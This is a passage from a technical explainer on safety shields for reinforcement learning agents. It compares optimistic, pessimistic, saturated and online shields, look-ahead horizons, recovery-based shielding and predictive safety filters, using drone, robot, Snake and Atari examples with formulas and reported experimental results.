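- If the shield allows the route, it has to block the reckless route on the right, or the policy that is reckless in both streets would always crash. It then also interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right, which is safe.

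The example can be adapted to other limits by changing the odds at the crossroads. For a limit of 10%, the drone could crash at once with probability 5%, get home with probability 85%, and end up in each of the two streets with probability 5%. Acting recklessly in one street then brings the total risk to exactly 10%, and doing so in both brings it to 15%.

The limit applies across all possible runs, but the shield observes only the run that happens. Judging the left street correctly would require knowing what the agent would have done in the right one. A program given the agent's whole policy in advance could check both streets together, but a shield has to work for any policy, including one that is still changing as the agent learns.

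### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield therefore has to assume how the agent would have acted on the paths it didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes the safest possible behavior on all of them, and a *pessimistic shield*, which assumes the most dangerous.

Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable risk from state $s$, now without a time limit, and let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable risk after taking action $a$ there. Let $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ be the corresponding highest risks. For an agent that doesn't choose at random, the optimistic shield adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken along its path, and the pessimistic shield adds up the extra safety:

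$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_{k=0}^{t} q_k\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

$$\text{incurred safety}=\sum_{k=0}^{t} q_k\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,a_k)\big).$$

The weight $q_k$ is the probability of following this path up to step $k$. If the limit is $\nu$ and the run starts in $s_0$, the optimistic shield allows an action as long as the incurred risk is at most $\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$. The pessimistic shield allows a risky action only once the incurred safety is at least $V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu$. Both shields replace a rejected action with one of the safest available.

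In the three streets, the lowest possible risk is 10% and the limit is 20%, so the optimistic shield has a budget of 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 9 of them by raising the lowest possible risk to 19%. The second would add $0.9\times 9=8.1$ points, but only 1 is left, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 27.1%, which must fall by at least 7.1 points to meet the limit. It blocks the first shortcut, which would not lower that risk. The detour lowers it by 8.1 points to 19%, so the shield then allows the second shortcut. With either shield, the drone takes one shortcut and its total risk is 19%.

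At the crossroads, both shields do badly. Each reckless route is on a path with only a 50% probability, so it adds 50 percentage points of risk, exactly the optimistic shield's budget. The optimistic shield therefore allows the reckless route in both streets, and a drone that is reckless in both always crashes. The pessimistic shield blocks both routes, although it could safely allow one.

Weighting each path by its probability makes the optimistic shield even weaker on long runs. After ten random turns with even odds, the path so far has a probability of less than 0.1%, so a certain crash there adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. A reckless agent can therefore pass the check on every such path and still crash on nearly all of them.

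The optimistic and pessimistic shields each have one full guarantee and a weak form of the other. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, and the choices it allows on any one path are ones that some safe policy could have made. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, and it interferes only while the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. The $\delta$-shield lacks even the weak guarantees. The optimistic and pessimistic shields can't cause a deadlock, because a safest action always exists, but they can cause stalling. For example, an optimistic shield can strand the drone on its flat roof once the risk budget is used up.

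### Building a shield from experience

Some shields between these extremes are safe but would break the limit if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues call them *saturated* and prove that every MDP has at least one. The crossroads has many. One allows the reckless route only on the left, another only on the right, and others split the allowance, for example by letting the drone choose that route with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right.

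No general method is known for computing a saturated shield outright, but a program can approach one step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past choices, each stored with the history that led up to it. For each entry, the program does three things:

1. It provisionally allows the choice after that history.
2. It calculates the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would let through.
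3. It keeps the change if this risk is within the limit, and otherwise undoes it.

If the log for the crossroads begins with the reckless route on the left, the program allows it, because the highest risk is then 50%. It then rejects the reckless route on the right, because allowing both would raise the highest risk to 100%. If the entries were in the opposite order, it would allow the right and reject the left. A useless choice early in the log can therefore use up the allowed risk and cause the program to reject a more useful one later.

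Heck and colleagues call this method offline construction. Their online version can start without a log. It collects the agent's choices during each episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and applies the same procedure before the next. The shield therefore always blocks a risky choice the first time, but may allow it from the next episode on. Its decisions stay fixed within an episode, unlike those of a shield that looks ahead from each new state as the agent moves.

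Heck and colleagues prove that enlarging the shield during an episode can let unsafe policies through, even though every shield in the sequence is safe. In this approach, the program checks a risky choice as soon as the agent proposes it, and allows it immediately if the enlarged shield is still safe. This avoids the seemingly wasteful wait until the end of the episode.

At the crossroads, the shield initially allows only the safest actions, and the agent would take the reckless route in either street. If the wind blows the drone to the left during the first episode, the program calculates that allowing the reckless route on the left gives a maximum risk of 50%, so it allows that route and the drone crashes. The same happens on the right, so the drone is certain to crash in its first episode. Either enlarged shield would have been safe if the program had chosen it before the wind blew, but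 the program chooses afterwards and always allows the reckless route in the street the drone has entered. Updating the shield only between episodes prevents this, because the allowed actions in both streets are fixed before the drone reaches the crossroads.

### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues compared eight shields on four tasks. In one, an agent crosses a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. In two others, a drone makes deliveries on maps of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells. In the fourth, a battery-powered device must serve as many requests as possible. Each task was tested with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that preferred safe choices, and an agent that acted at random, each under three limits. The table gives the results for the greedy drone with a limit of 20%. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged, and the last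 two columns refer to the smaller map.

| Shield | Crashes, smaller map | Allowed, smaller map | Crashes, larger map | Allowed, larger map | Checks per second | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% | 91.2% | 100% | – | – |
| Classical (safest actions only) | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 2,700 | 2 |
| $\delta$-shield | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 2,600 | 2 |
| Additive $\delta$-shield | 24.0% | 100% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 2,600 | 2 |
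| Optimistic | 24.2% | 100% | 58.6% | 96.7% | 1,800 | 4 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 2,300 | 2 |
| Online (built between episodes) | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% | 700 | 432 |
| Offline (built from logs) | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% | 1,600 | 229 |
| Offline, current state only | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0% | 16.0% | 1,200 | 194 |

The pessimistic shield is safe, but it was no more useful here than the classical one. The $\delta$-shield also did no better, because all four tasks can be done without risk, and in that case it forbids every risky choice. The comparison therefore puts the $\delta$-shield at a disadvantage, since Jansen and colleagues designed it for environments where some risk is unavoidable.

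The additive version blocked either too much or too little. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. The worst case was the battery-powered device, where the greedy agent reached an unsafe state in 47.9% of runs under a limit of 1%. But on the larger drone map, it stayed within the 20% limit and allowed more than any of the safe shields, though nothing guaranteed this in advance.

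The shields built from experience stayed within the limit and were usually the most permissive of the shields that did. They still interfered with agents that needed no shield. On the smaller drone map, the timid agent crashed in only 1.4% of runs without a shield. A maximally permissive shield with a 5% limit would never have blocked its choices, but the offline shield blocked 14.5% of them and the online shield 18.9%.

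These shields also depend on the same histories recurring. For the random drone on the smaller map, the offline shield allowed no more than the classical one even at a 20% limit, probably because a random agent rarely repeats the same sequence of moves. A variant that uses only the current state allowed 81.2% of that agent's choices, compared with 72.2% for the offline and classical shields. For the greedy agent on the same map, the variant did much worse than the full offline shield, as the table shows. In most tasks, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after about 40,000 logged steps.

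Heck and colleagues measured how many choices each shield allowed but did not report how much reward the agents earned, so the percentages may not reflect how much the extra freedom matters to the task. The shields needed modest time and memory. The slowest in the table made 700 checks a second, and none used more than 500 megabytes. The online shield slowed down as episodes grew longer, from 700 checks a second with 50-step episodes to about 300 with 200-step ones. The largest model had 87,000 states, far fewer than the $10^{12}$ of the *Pac-Man* maze, and the guarantees require the exact probability of every transition in the model.

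## How does an online shield judge actions as the agent moves?

The static shield for the largest *Pac-Man* maze took hours to compute because the program rated the moves in every state of its model, although a game reaches only a tiny share of those states. An online shield rates only the moves that the agent is about to face. This takes far less computation, but it has to finish while the agent is moving.

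In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) consider tasks where the agent doesn't have to decide at every step, so the shield can assess the next actions between decisions. One of their examples is a robot that inspects machines in a factory. Transporters carry parts along the same corridors, some of which are too narrow for two vehicles. Once the robot enters a corridor, it drives to the far end before choosing the next one. While it drives, the shield calculates how risky each of the next corridors would be. Könighofer and colleagues kept this algorithm in their 2022 paper and extended the experiments.

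### From the current corridor to the next junction

The shield needs a map of the corridors and a behaviour model for each transporter, which gives the probability that the transporter takes each corridor at each junction. The designers can write this model from what they know about the site, or estimate it by watching the transporters, as Jansen and colleagues did with the ghosts.

A complete MDP of the factory would need a state for every combination of positions and planned routes. The program never builds it. Each time the robot enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP of the near future instead:

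1. It starts from the current positions of all vehicles and follows every route the transporters might take until the robot reaches the junction. The robot makes no choices in this phase, so the result is a set of situations in which it might arrive, each with a probability.
2. It extends each situation by another $h$ steps, the horizon. In these steps the robot also chooses a corridor at every junction it reaches.
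3. For each corridor that the robot could take at the first junction, it calculates the lowest possible risk of a collision.

The horizon therefore starts at the junction. If the robot is four cells away and $h$ is 15, the model covers the next 19 steps.

For the third step, let $x(s)$ be the lowest probability of a collision between state $s$ and the end of the model. How to calculate it depends on what happens in $s$:

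$$x(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a collision}\\ 0 & \text{if the model ends in } s \text{ without one}\\ \min_c x(s_c) & \text{if the robot chooses a corridor } c\\ \sum_c B(c)\,x(s_c) & \text{if a transporter chooses a corridor } c\\ x(s') & \text{if a vehicle moves on by one cell.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_c$ is the state after $c$ is chosen, $s'$ is the state after the move, and $B(c)$ is the probability from the transporter's behaviour model. Every state records how many steps have passed, so the model contains no loops and the program can calculate each value once, starting from the end.

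The program rates a corridor by removing the alternatives at the first junction and taking the value of $x$ for the robot's current state. Like the static $\delta$-shield, it assumes the safest possible choices at all later junctions. Könighofer and colleagues mention that a shield could instead assume the most dangerous later choices, which would give a stronger guarantee but block more corridors.

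### Correcting the verdict on the way

Suppose the junction offers a left and a right corridor, and a transporter is approaching from the other side. Before the robot arrives, the transporter will turn into the left corridor with probability 25% or into the right one with probability 75%. If both vehicles end up in the same corridor, they collide with probability 80%. Otherwise the risk within the horizon is 4%. The two options then have the values

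$$\text{left: } 0.25\times 0.8+0.75\times 0.04=23\%,\qquad \text{right: } 0.75\times 0.8+0.25\times 0.04=61\%.$$

With a relative threshold of $\delta=0.5$, the shield allows any option up to twice as risky as the safest one. The cut-off here is 46%, so it blocks the right corridor and allows the left.

Now the transporter turns left after all. Taking the left corridor carries a risk of 80% and taking the right one 4%, so the shield is blocking the safer corridor and allowing the riskier one. Könighofer and colleagues therefore have the program repeat the calculation whenever another agent makes a choice, if enough time remains before the junction. Repeating it takes little computation, because the program reuses the values it has already calculated and only changes the starting state. It can skip any corridor with a risk of exactly zero, because the robot can avoid a collision there whatever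 the other agents choose.

The correction doesn't help if the transporter turns at the last moment. The robot then arrives with a safety judgment averaged over the transporter's possible moves, rather than one based on the turn the transporter made.

### Always one way on, however bad

The relative threshold can't cause a deadlock, because the safest option always passes a comparison with itself. Every corridor on the map must also end at a junction with at least one way out.

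But the safest option always passes, however dangerous it is. If transporters are closing in from both sides and the risk is 90% in the left corridor and 95% in the right, the shield still sends the robot left, even at the strictest setting, $\delta=1$. Stopping might be better, but it is available only if the designers have included it among the options.

A fixed limit would block both corridors and leave the robot deadlocked. The 2022 paper avoids this, as Pranger and Könighofer's software does, by allowing the safest option when none meets the limit. Neither the relative threshold nor this exception caps the risk of a whole run, because individually acceptable risks still add up, as in Heck and colleagues' three-street example.

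Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, avoid this by splitting the total limit $\epsilon$ into an allowance $\epsilon_t$ for each step, with

$$\sum_{t}\epsilon_t\le\epsilon.$$

Goodall and Belardinelli's method trains a backup policy for safety alongside the agent's own policy. At step $t$, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy chooses every action after that. If this probability is below $\epsilon_t$, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The backup policy always has an action to take, so there is no deadlock. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state over the whole run stays within $\epsilon$, provided that the checks are correct and the backup policy meets this limit from every starting state.

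Splitting a 5% risk limit evenly over 1,000 steps allows only 0.005% per step, so in a risky environment the backup policy may choose most of the actions. In one version of the method, the shield calculates the risk at run time over a finite horizon, using transition probabilities estimated from the agent's experience, so the guarantee is statistical.

### Seconds per decision in *Snake*

Könighofer and colleagues timed their algorithm on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through a maze and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent finishes. A snake loses if it runs into the other snake or its own body. The crossings are the decision points, and the shield begins to analyse the next crossing as soon as the snake enters a corridor.

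Shield computation time was measured 200 times per setting, with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation took less than one second. At a horizon of 20, the average was still below one second, but the slowest computation took about three seconds. Close to 30, the average was more than 10 seconds and the slowest took minutes.

Computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. Between horizons of 17 and 20, the slowest time roughly tripled or grew even more. If it tripled again with every further three steps, the slowest computation at a horizon of 29 would take about 80 seconds, which is consistent with the reported times of minutes. At this rate, a computer ten times as fast could extend the horizon by only about six steps in the same time.

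The length of the snakes made little difference, even though the number of ways a snake can lie in the maze grows exponentially with its length. Könighofer and colleagues give an upper bound on the size of the small MDP, which grows in proportion to

$$h\cdot l^{\,n_a}\cdot l^{\,n_e},$$

where $l$ is the length of the snakes and $n_a$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of decision points that the agent and its opponent can reach within the horizon. If each snake can reach three crossings, going from length 10 to 15 raises this bound by a factor of $1.5^6\approx 11$. The measured times hardly moved, so the bound must be far above the typical case. It does indicate what makes the problem hard, though. Every additional crossing within the horizon multiplies the bound by $l$, and every additional snake brings a factor of its own.

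A horizon that was feasible to compute was enough for this game. With $h=15$, the shielded snake lost no training games through collisions.

### Why the six hours are not a fair comparison

Könighofer and colleagues compare these times with the roughly six hours that the static *Pac-Man* shield took, with a horizon of only 10, on a comparably large map. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between a second and six hours is less decisive than it looks.

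The games and the computers were different, and *Pac-Man* had four opponents where *Snake* had one. The static computation also saved time by analysing one ghost at a time. Some of these differences favour the static method and others favour the online one. The larger problem with the comparison is that the six hours covered every decision the player would ever need to make, while the one second covers a single decision. At one second per decision, an online shield has used six hours of computing after 21,600 decisions. An agent may need more decisions than that to learn its task, and a static shield would handle all of them by looking up results in a table.

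They also estimate that a static shield for *Snake* with a horizon near 30 would take days to compute, since each of thousands of decision states would need more than 10 seconds. This estimate assumes that each state is computed separately. Nearby states share most of their future, and a program that processes the whole model at once calculates the shared part only once. However, this requires the whole model to fit into memory, which it may not in a large maze with long snakes.

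The case for the online shield is clearer when the table would be too large to store. Scarbro and colleagues point to such an example in their work on agents with unreliable perception. Their shield receives a set of states the agent might be in, and the number of possible sets doubles with every state the perception system can report, so twenty states give more than a million sets. An online shield has to deal only with the sets that come up.

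### Time to think, and somewhere to wait

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their shield is not guaranteed to finish its computation before the agent reaches the junction. They therefore recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait and where the average time between decisions is longer than the average computation time. A factory robot meets both conditions, since it can stop at a junction and a single job may take minutes. The method does not suit a drone that cannot hover and has to steer several times a second.

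The decision points also have to be sparse. If every state is a decision point, the agent has almost no time between decisions, and the small MDP branches at every step and grows large. The method would probably not work without changes for the delivery drone, which picks a direction in each grid cell.

One recommendation is to choose a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points, so that the analysis of a corridor reaches at least its far end. The shield cannot detect a trap beyond the horizon, however long the horizon is.

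### Looking ahead in a game emulator

An online shield can test actions in a simulator instead of building an MDP. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) did this for games from the Atari 2600 console in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. Nobody has a formal model of these games, because their rules are contained in the program code. But researchers run them on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so the shield can play a few moves ahead, check the outcome, and return to the earlier state.

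Before each move, the shield simulates what the agent would do over the next $H$ steps. If nothing bad happens, the agent's move goes ahead, and the check has taken little computation. Otherwise, the shield tries other sequences of actions and, among the moves that begin a safe sequence, picks the one the agent ranks highest. With 18 possible actions, there are up to $18^H$ sequences to try (1.9 million for $H=5$ and 3.6 trillion for $H=10$), but the shield usually finds a safe one long before it has tried them all.

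If no safe sequence exists, the shield lets the agent take the action it had already chosen. This prevents deadlock, as the relative threshold does, but the protection is even weaker, because Könighofer's shield would still limit the agent to actions close to the least bad one.

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 42 safety rules for 31 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others apply to a single game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. The team tested six agents trained with well-known algorithms and counted a rule as satisfied only if the agent kept it in every test run.

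| Safety rules, out of 42 | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by all six agents | 24 | 22 |
| Satisfied by all six agents | 4 | 9 |

Four of the five rules that the shield added to the second row are shallow, the researchers' term for rules where any violation results from something the agent did within the last ten frames. One of them is the rule against overheating the gun. The agent can still prevent overheating by holding its fire in the last frame before it would happen, so a short look ahead is enough.

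The shield could not enforce most of the other rules. In *Bowling*, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss, which is too far ahead for any practical search. The full version of the paper, which counts 43 rules, gives results for two of the agents with a horizon of five steps. The agent trained with DQN, an early deep-learning method, broke 26 of the rules in all 30 test runs, both with and without the shield. The agent trained with IQN, the safest of those tested, broke 21 rules in all runs, again with and without the shield. The shield improved compliance with several of the remaining rules, mainly those that an agent already followed in most runs.

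The safer agents scored only slightly higher on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest this as a reason ordinary training had not removed the violations, since the agents had little to gain from avoiding them.

These results come from unusually good conditions. The emulator is an exact copy of the game and can stop and rewind at any moment, and the games are deterministic apart from the randomness at the start. A robot has no such copy of its surroundings. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a neural network that learns to predict the game. It also trains safety critics, which estimate the harm that may follow the last simulated step. The shield can then account for later events without simulating them, but its accuracy depends on the critics' estimates.

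### Doing part of the work in advance

Some recent methods shorten the wait by doing part of the computation at design time and the rest at run time. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study a robot in unknown territory that sees obstacles only when it gets close to them. They divide its square field of view into at least 400 cells, any combination of which may contain obstacles. Preparing a static shield for every combination would require computing at least $2^{400}$ shields, and computing a new shield from scratch whenever the view changes would take too long.

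One method computes a small shield for each cell in advance, assuming that cell is blocked. At run time, the program looks up the shields for the cells that are actually blocked and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. Shields that are correct individually can still leave the robot in a deadlock when combined, for example if one allows only a left turn in some position and another allows only a right turn. The program therefore removes such positions with the same kind of backward passes that compute a static shield. This takes less time than a full computation because the small shields have already ruled out many moves.

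The preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. In 70 randomly generated navigation tasks, the update at each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. Updating was up to five times faster than computing from scratch, with the largest gains on the finest grid. It is still slow for this robot, whose model uses time steps of a tenth of a second.

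This shield guarantees safety without a time limit, unlike one that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It treats everything outside the field of view as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay within the area it has already seen. If a newly discovered obstacle leaves the new shield with no safe action at the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one works. Corsi and colleagues prove that this is safe as long as the obstacles don't move, but they also report that the robot sometimes got stuck.

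The time per check depends heavily on how much uncertainty the shield must handle. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields for an agent that doesn't know exactly where it is. In an aircraft taxiing task, a shield that keeps a single estimate of the position took 9.4 microseconds per check. One that samples possible futures took 21 milliseconds, and one that computes bounds by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, took 83 milliseconds. In a larger refuelling task, the single-estimate shield still took less than a millisecond and the sampling shield took 384 milliseconds, while the linear programming shield was no longer feasible.

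Even short checks add up during training because the agent takes a very large number of steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the checks account for most of the training time if the shield runs at every step. A shorter horizon makes the checks faster, but the shield may then block harmless actions, because it allows an action only if a backup policy can bring the agent back to a known safe region within the horizon. The *Snake* shield, by contrast, misses more dangers when its horizon is short.

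## How far ahead must an online shield look to keep a way back to safety?

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may take only actions that their online shield allows and still reach a situation where every available action is likely to cause an accident, because the danger lay beyond the shield's horizon. The horizon length needed to prevent this depends on the application.

### How many steps the vehicle needs

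Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall is at $d=9$, $v=5$ and can change its speed by at most 1 in each step. If it brakes as hard as it can, it covers 4, 3 and 2 cells in the first three steps and crashes in the fourth. A three-step search therefore finds a crash-free path, but a four-step search finds none.

The static computation added this same state to the dangerous states in its fourth pass. The numbers match because the two methods do the same calculation in different orders. Let $D_k$ be the set of unsafe and dangerous states found after $k$ passes. In a model without chance,

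$$s\in D_k\iff\text{every path from } s \text{ reaches an unsafe state within } k \text{ steps.}$$

For $k=0$, both conditions mean that $s$ is already unsafe. For larger $k$, the static program adds a state if all its actions lead into $D_{k-1}$. A $k$-step search fails if the remaining $(k-1)$-step search fails after every first action, which by induction also means that every action leads into $D_{k-1}$. If the environment also moves, the two conditions still match as long as the search assumes the worst reply to each action.

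An online shield can therefore search $k$ steps from the state that a proposed action leads to and get the same verdict as the static program after $k$ passes. For the vehicle, the fifth pass added nothing, so searching four steps reproduces the static shield exactly, and searching further would only take longer.

When accidents happen by chance, the risk of one within $h$ steps can keep rising as $h$ grows, so there may be no finite horizon at which it equals the risk over an unlimited horizon.

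### When no practical horizon is long enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that every dangerous state leads to an unsafe one within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, whatever the agent does. For a car, $H^*$ is at most the time it takes to stop, and for the vehicle at the wall it is 4.

Their method trains the agent to avoid dangerous states instead of blocking its actions. After a violation, the agent receives a penalty of $C$ in every later step. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the best policy never takes an action that leads to a dangerous state, provided that

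$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough for $H^*=10$, but $H^*=500$ requires more than 151. The penalty has to grow because discounting makes a distant crash count for less. In the paper's experiments with simulated walking and running robots, a horizon of 10 steps worked slightly better than one of 5.

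Some systems have no such $H^*$. If the vehicle had no top speed, it could be one cell short of its stopping distance at any speed $v$, and hard braking would delay the crash until step $v-1$, so no horizon would be long enough for every speed. A model with finitely many states always has a sufficient horizon, but it may be very long. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates this with a robot next to a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. A two-step search does not reveal that stepping onto the belt is fatal. If the belt carried the robot for 500 steps, the search would have to cover all of them. Similarly, a delivery drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining charge may stay in the air for a long time before it falls.

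Looking further ahead quickly increases the computation a shield needs, as the *Snake* and Atari experiments showed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) reports the same problem for a shield that evaluates logical rules about nearby ghosts in *Pac-Man*. The size of the logical circuit and the time to evaluate it both grew exponentially with the horizon.

A longer horizon can make a shield less safe if its model is inaccurate. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) compares several horizons for a method that learns its model from experience. With a horizon of one step, the agent easily reached states with no safe action left. In a task with an obstacle, longer horizons reduced violations. But model errors accumulate with every predicted step, which could make violations more frequent again. The paper uses a horizon of five steps throughout.

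Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a learned model can estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within $\epsilon$ if it misjudges the probability of any outcome of a single step by at most $\epsilon/n$. For an estimate within 5 percentage points, this limit is a third of a percentage point over 15 steps and a thirtieth of a percentage point over 150.

### Checking the way back

A shield does not need to search for distant dangers if it accepts an action only when a backup policy could bring the agent from the next state to a lasting safe condition, such as standing still where nothing can hit it. The shield then only has to look far enough ahead to cover the way back to that condition.

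To keep a way back to safety, the shield has to simulate the backup policy and not just the agent. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular design that simulates the agent's controller and switches to a safety controller when the simulation predicts a violation. The switch can come too late. Suppose the agent always holds speed 5 and the shield simulates two steps. At $d=14$, the simulation reaches $d=9$ and then $d=4$ without a crash, so the shield lets the agent continue. At $d=9$, the simulation predicts a crash in the second step and the shield starts to brake, but the vehicle needs 10 cells to stop and only 9 remain.

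A longer simulation would give an earlier warning, but could make the shield intervene far too soon. With ten simulated steps, the vehicle would start braking more than 40 cells from the wall. Miller and colleagues explain that the switch is safe if it happens before the agent leaves the recoverable states.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives an algorithm that checks this at run time. The designers supply a backup policy and a set of lasting safe states, $X_{\text{inv}}$, in which the backup policy can keep the agent safe for ever. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state and tests whether it is recoverable:

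1. If the state is in $X_{\text{inv}}$, the test succeeds.
2. If the state is unsafe, the test fails.
3. Otherwise, the shield simulates one step of the backup policy and repeats the test on the resulting state. If it has not reached $X_{\text{inv}}$ after a fixed number of steps, the test fails.

Let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the agent's policy. The shielded policy is

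$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(x)=\begin{cases}\hat\pi(x) & \text{if } f(x,\hat\pi(x)) \text{ is recoverable}\\ \pi_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The shield repeats this test at every step, so the agent regains control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes. A running robot may only have to slow down briefly rather than stop.

Bastani proves by induction that the agent always stays in recoverable states. It starts in $X_{\text{inv}}$, which is recoverable by definition. Now suppose that its current state is recoverable. If the proposed action passes the test, the next state is recoverable too. If the action fails, the agent follows the backup policy, which takes it one step along a safe route to $X_{\text{inv}}$, so the next state is again recoverable. Since no recoverable state is unsafe and the backup policy always supplies an action, the agent never reaches an unsafe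 state or a deadlock, however long it runs.

The shield guarantees that the agent stays safe indefinitely, although each simulation is short. Each simulation follows a single path instead of searching a tree of possible actions, so its running time grows in proportion to the horizon. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the test as failed and use the backup policy. However, the proof assumes that the shield can predict the next state exactly.

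Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. Bastani calculated a region around the upright position in which a simple controller provably keeps the pole balanced, and used it as the lasting safe condition because a motionless, perfectly upright pole would topple at the slightest disturbance. A neural network learned to bring the cart and pole back to this region, and the shield simulated up to 100 steps of this recovery.

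In runs of 200 steps, the agent stayed safe with or without the shield, but travelled further without it. In runs of 1,000 steps, which the agent had not trained for, its safety rate stayed at 100% with the shield but fell to almost zero without it. A version of the shield without the recovery policy also kept the agent safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the balanced region.

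### Safe states that the shield rejects

The recoverable states usually make up only part of the winning region, because the backup policy may be unable to save the agent from a state where another policy could. For the vehicle at the wall, immediate hard braking is the best response, so with enough simulated steps every state in the winning region is recoverable. But suppose the backup policy holds the current speed for one step before it brakes. From speed 5, the vehicle covers 5 cells in that step and 10 more while braking, so it needs 15 cells. If it is 10 to 14 cells from the wall, it could still stop by braking immediately, but the shield classifies the state as unrecoverable.

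A short horizon can have a similar effect. Even if it brakes immediately, the vehicle needs five steps to stop from speed 5. If the shield allows only three steps for recovery, it rejects speeds 4 and 5 at any distance from the wall. The table shows how many free cells the vehicle needs.

| Speed | Winning region | Recoverable, late braking | Recoverable, immediate braking within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
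| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | never |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | never |

A backup policy that can only brake also rejects states from which the agent could steer around an obstacle.

Designers must also ensure that the chosen safe condition lasts. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose state is recoverable if it can brake safely to a stop. This is enough among fixed walls, but a robot that stops in the path of a truck is not safe.

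### Planning a new way back at every step

Control engineers have developed a related device, the *predictive safety filter*, which looks for a new way back at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate this search as an optimisation problem. If $u_L$ is the agent's proposed action, the filter looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

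$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ &\lVert u_L-u_0\rVert\\ \text{subject to}\quad & x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\\ & x_i\in X,\quad u_i\in U\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,N-1,\\ & x_N\in S.\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state, $X$ is the set of permitted states and $U$ is the set of permitted actions. The *terminal safe set* $S$ plays the same role as $X_{\text{inv}}$. Once the system is in $S$, a known controller can keep it safe for ever. The filter carries out only the first action of the plan, $u_0$. If the agent's proposed action can start a safe plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that allows such a plan.

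The filter can accept states that a poor backup policy could not recover from. At $d=10$, $v=5$, it would find the plan to brake immediately, even if the engineers' standard braking manoeuvre starts a step late. But it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, whereas Bastani's shield runs one simulation.

Sometimes the filter cannot find a new $N$-step plan, even though it found one in the previous step. It can then look for a plan of $N-1$ steps, which always exists because the rest of the old plan still leads to $S$. If the search for a full-length plan keeps failing, the filter shortens the horizon one step at a time until the system reaches $S$ and the known controller takes over. This argument corresponds to Bastani's induction, with a stored plan instead of the fixed backup policy.

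Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for model errors by adding safety margins that grow towards the end of the plan. They prove that for any choice of margins, the system stays safe with the required probability if the model error is small enough and a first plan exists. The theorem does not give this error limit, so they suggest estimating it through repeated simulations.

In a simulated test, the filter had to keep a pendulum from going past 185 degrees while an agent learned to swing it from hanging straight down to standing upright, at 180 degrees. The terminal safe set was a region around the hanging position, so even near the top the filter needed a plan that would bring the pendulum back down within 20 steps. The agent learned the swing in eight attempts, a total of 30 seconds, without breaking the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the agent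 broke the limits while learning.

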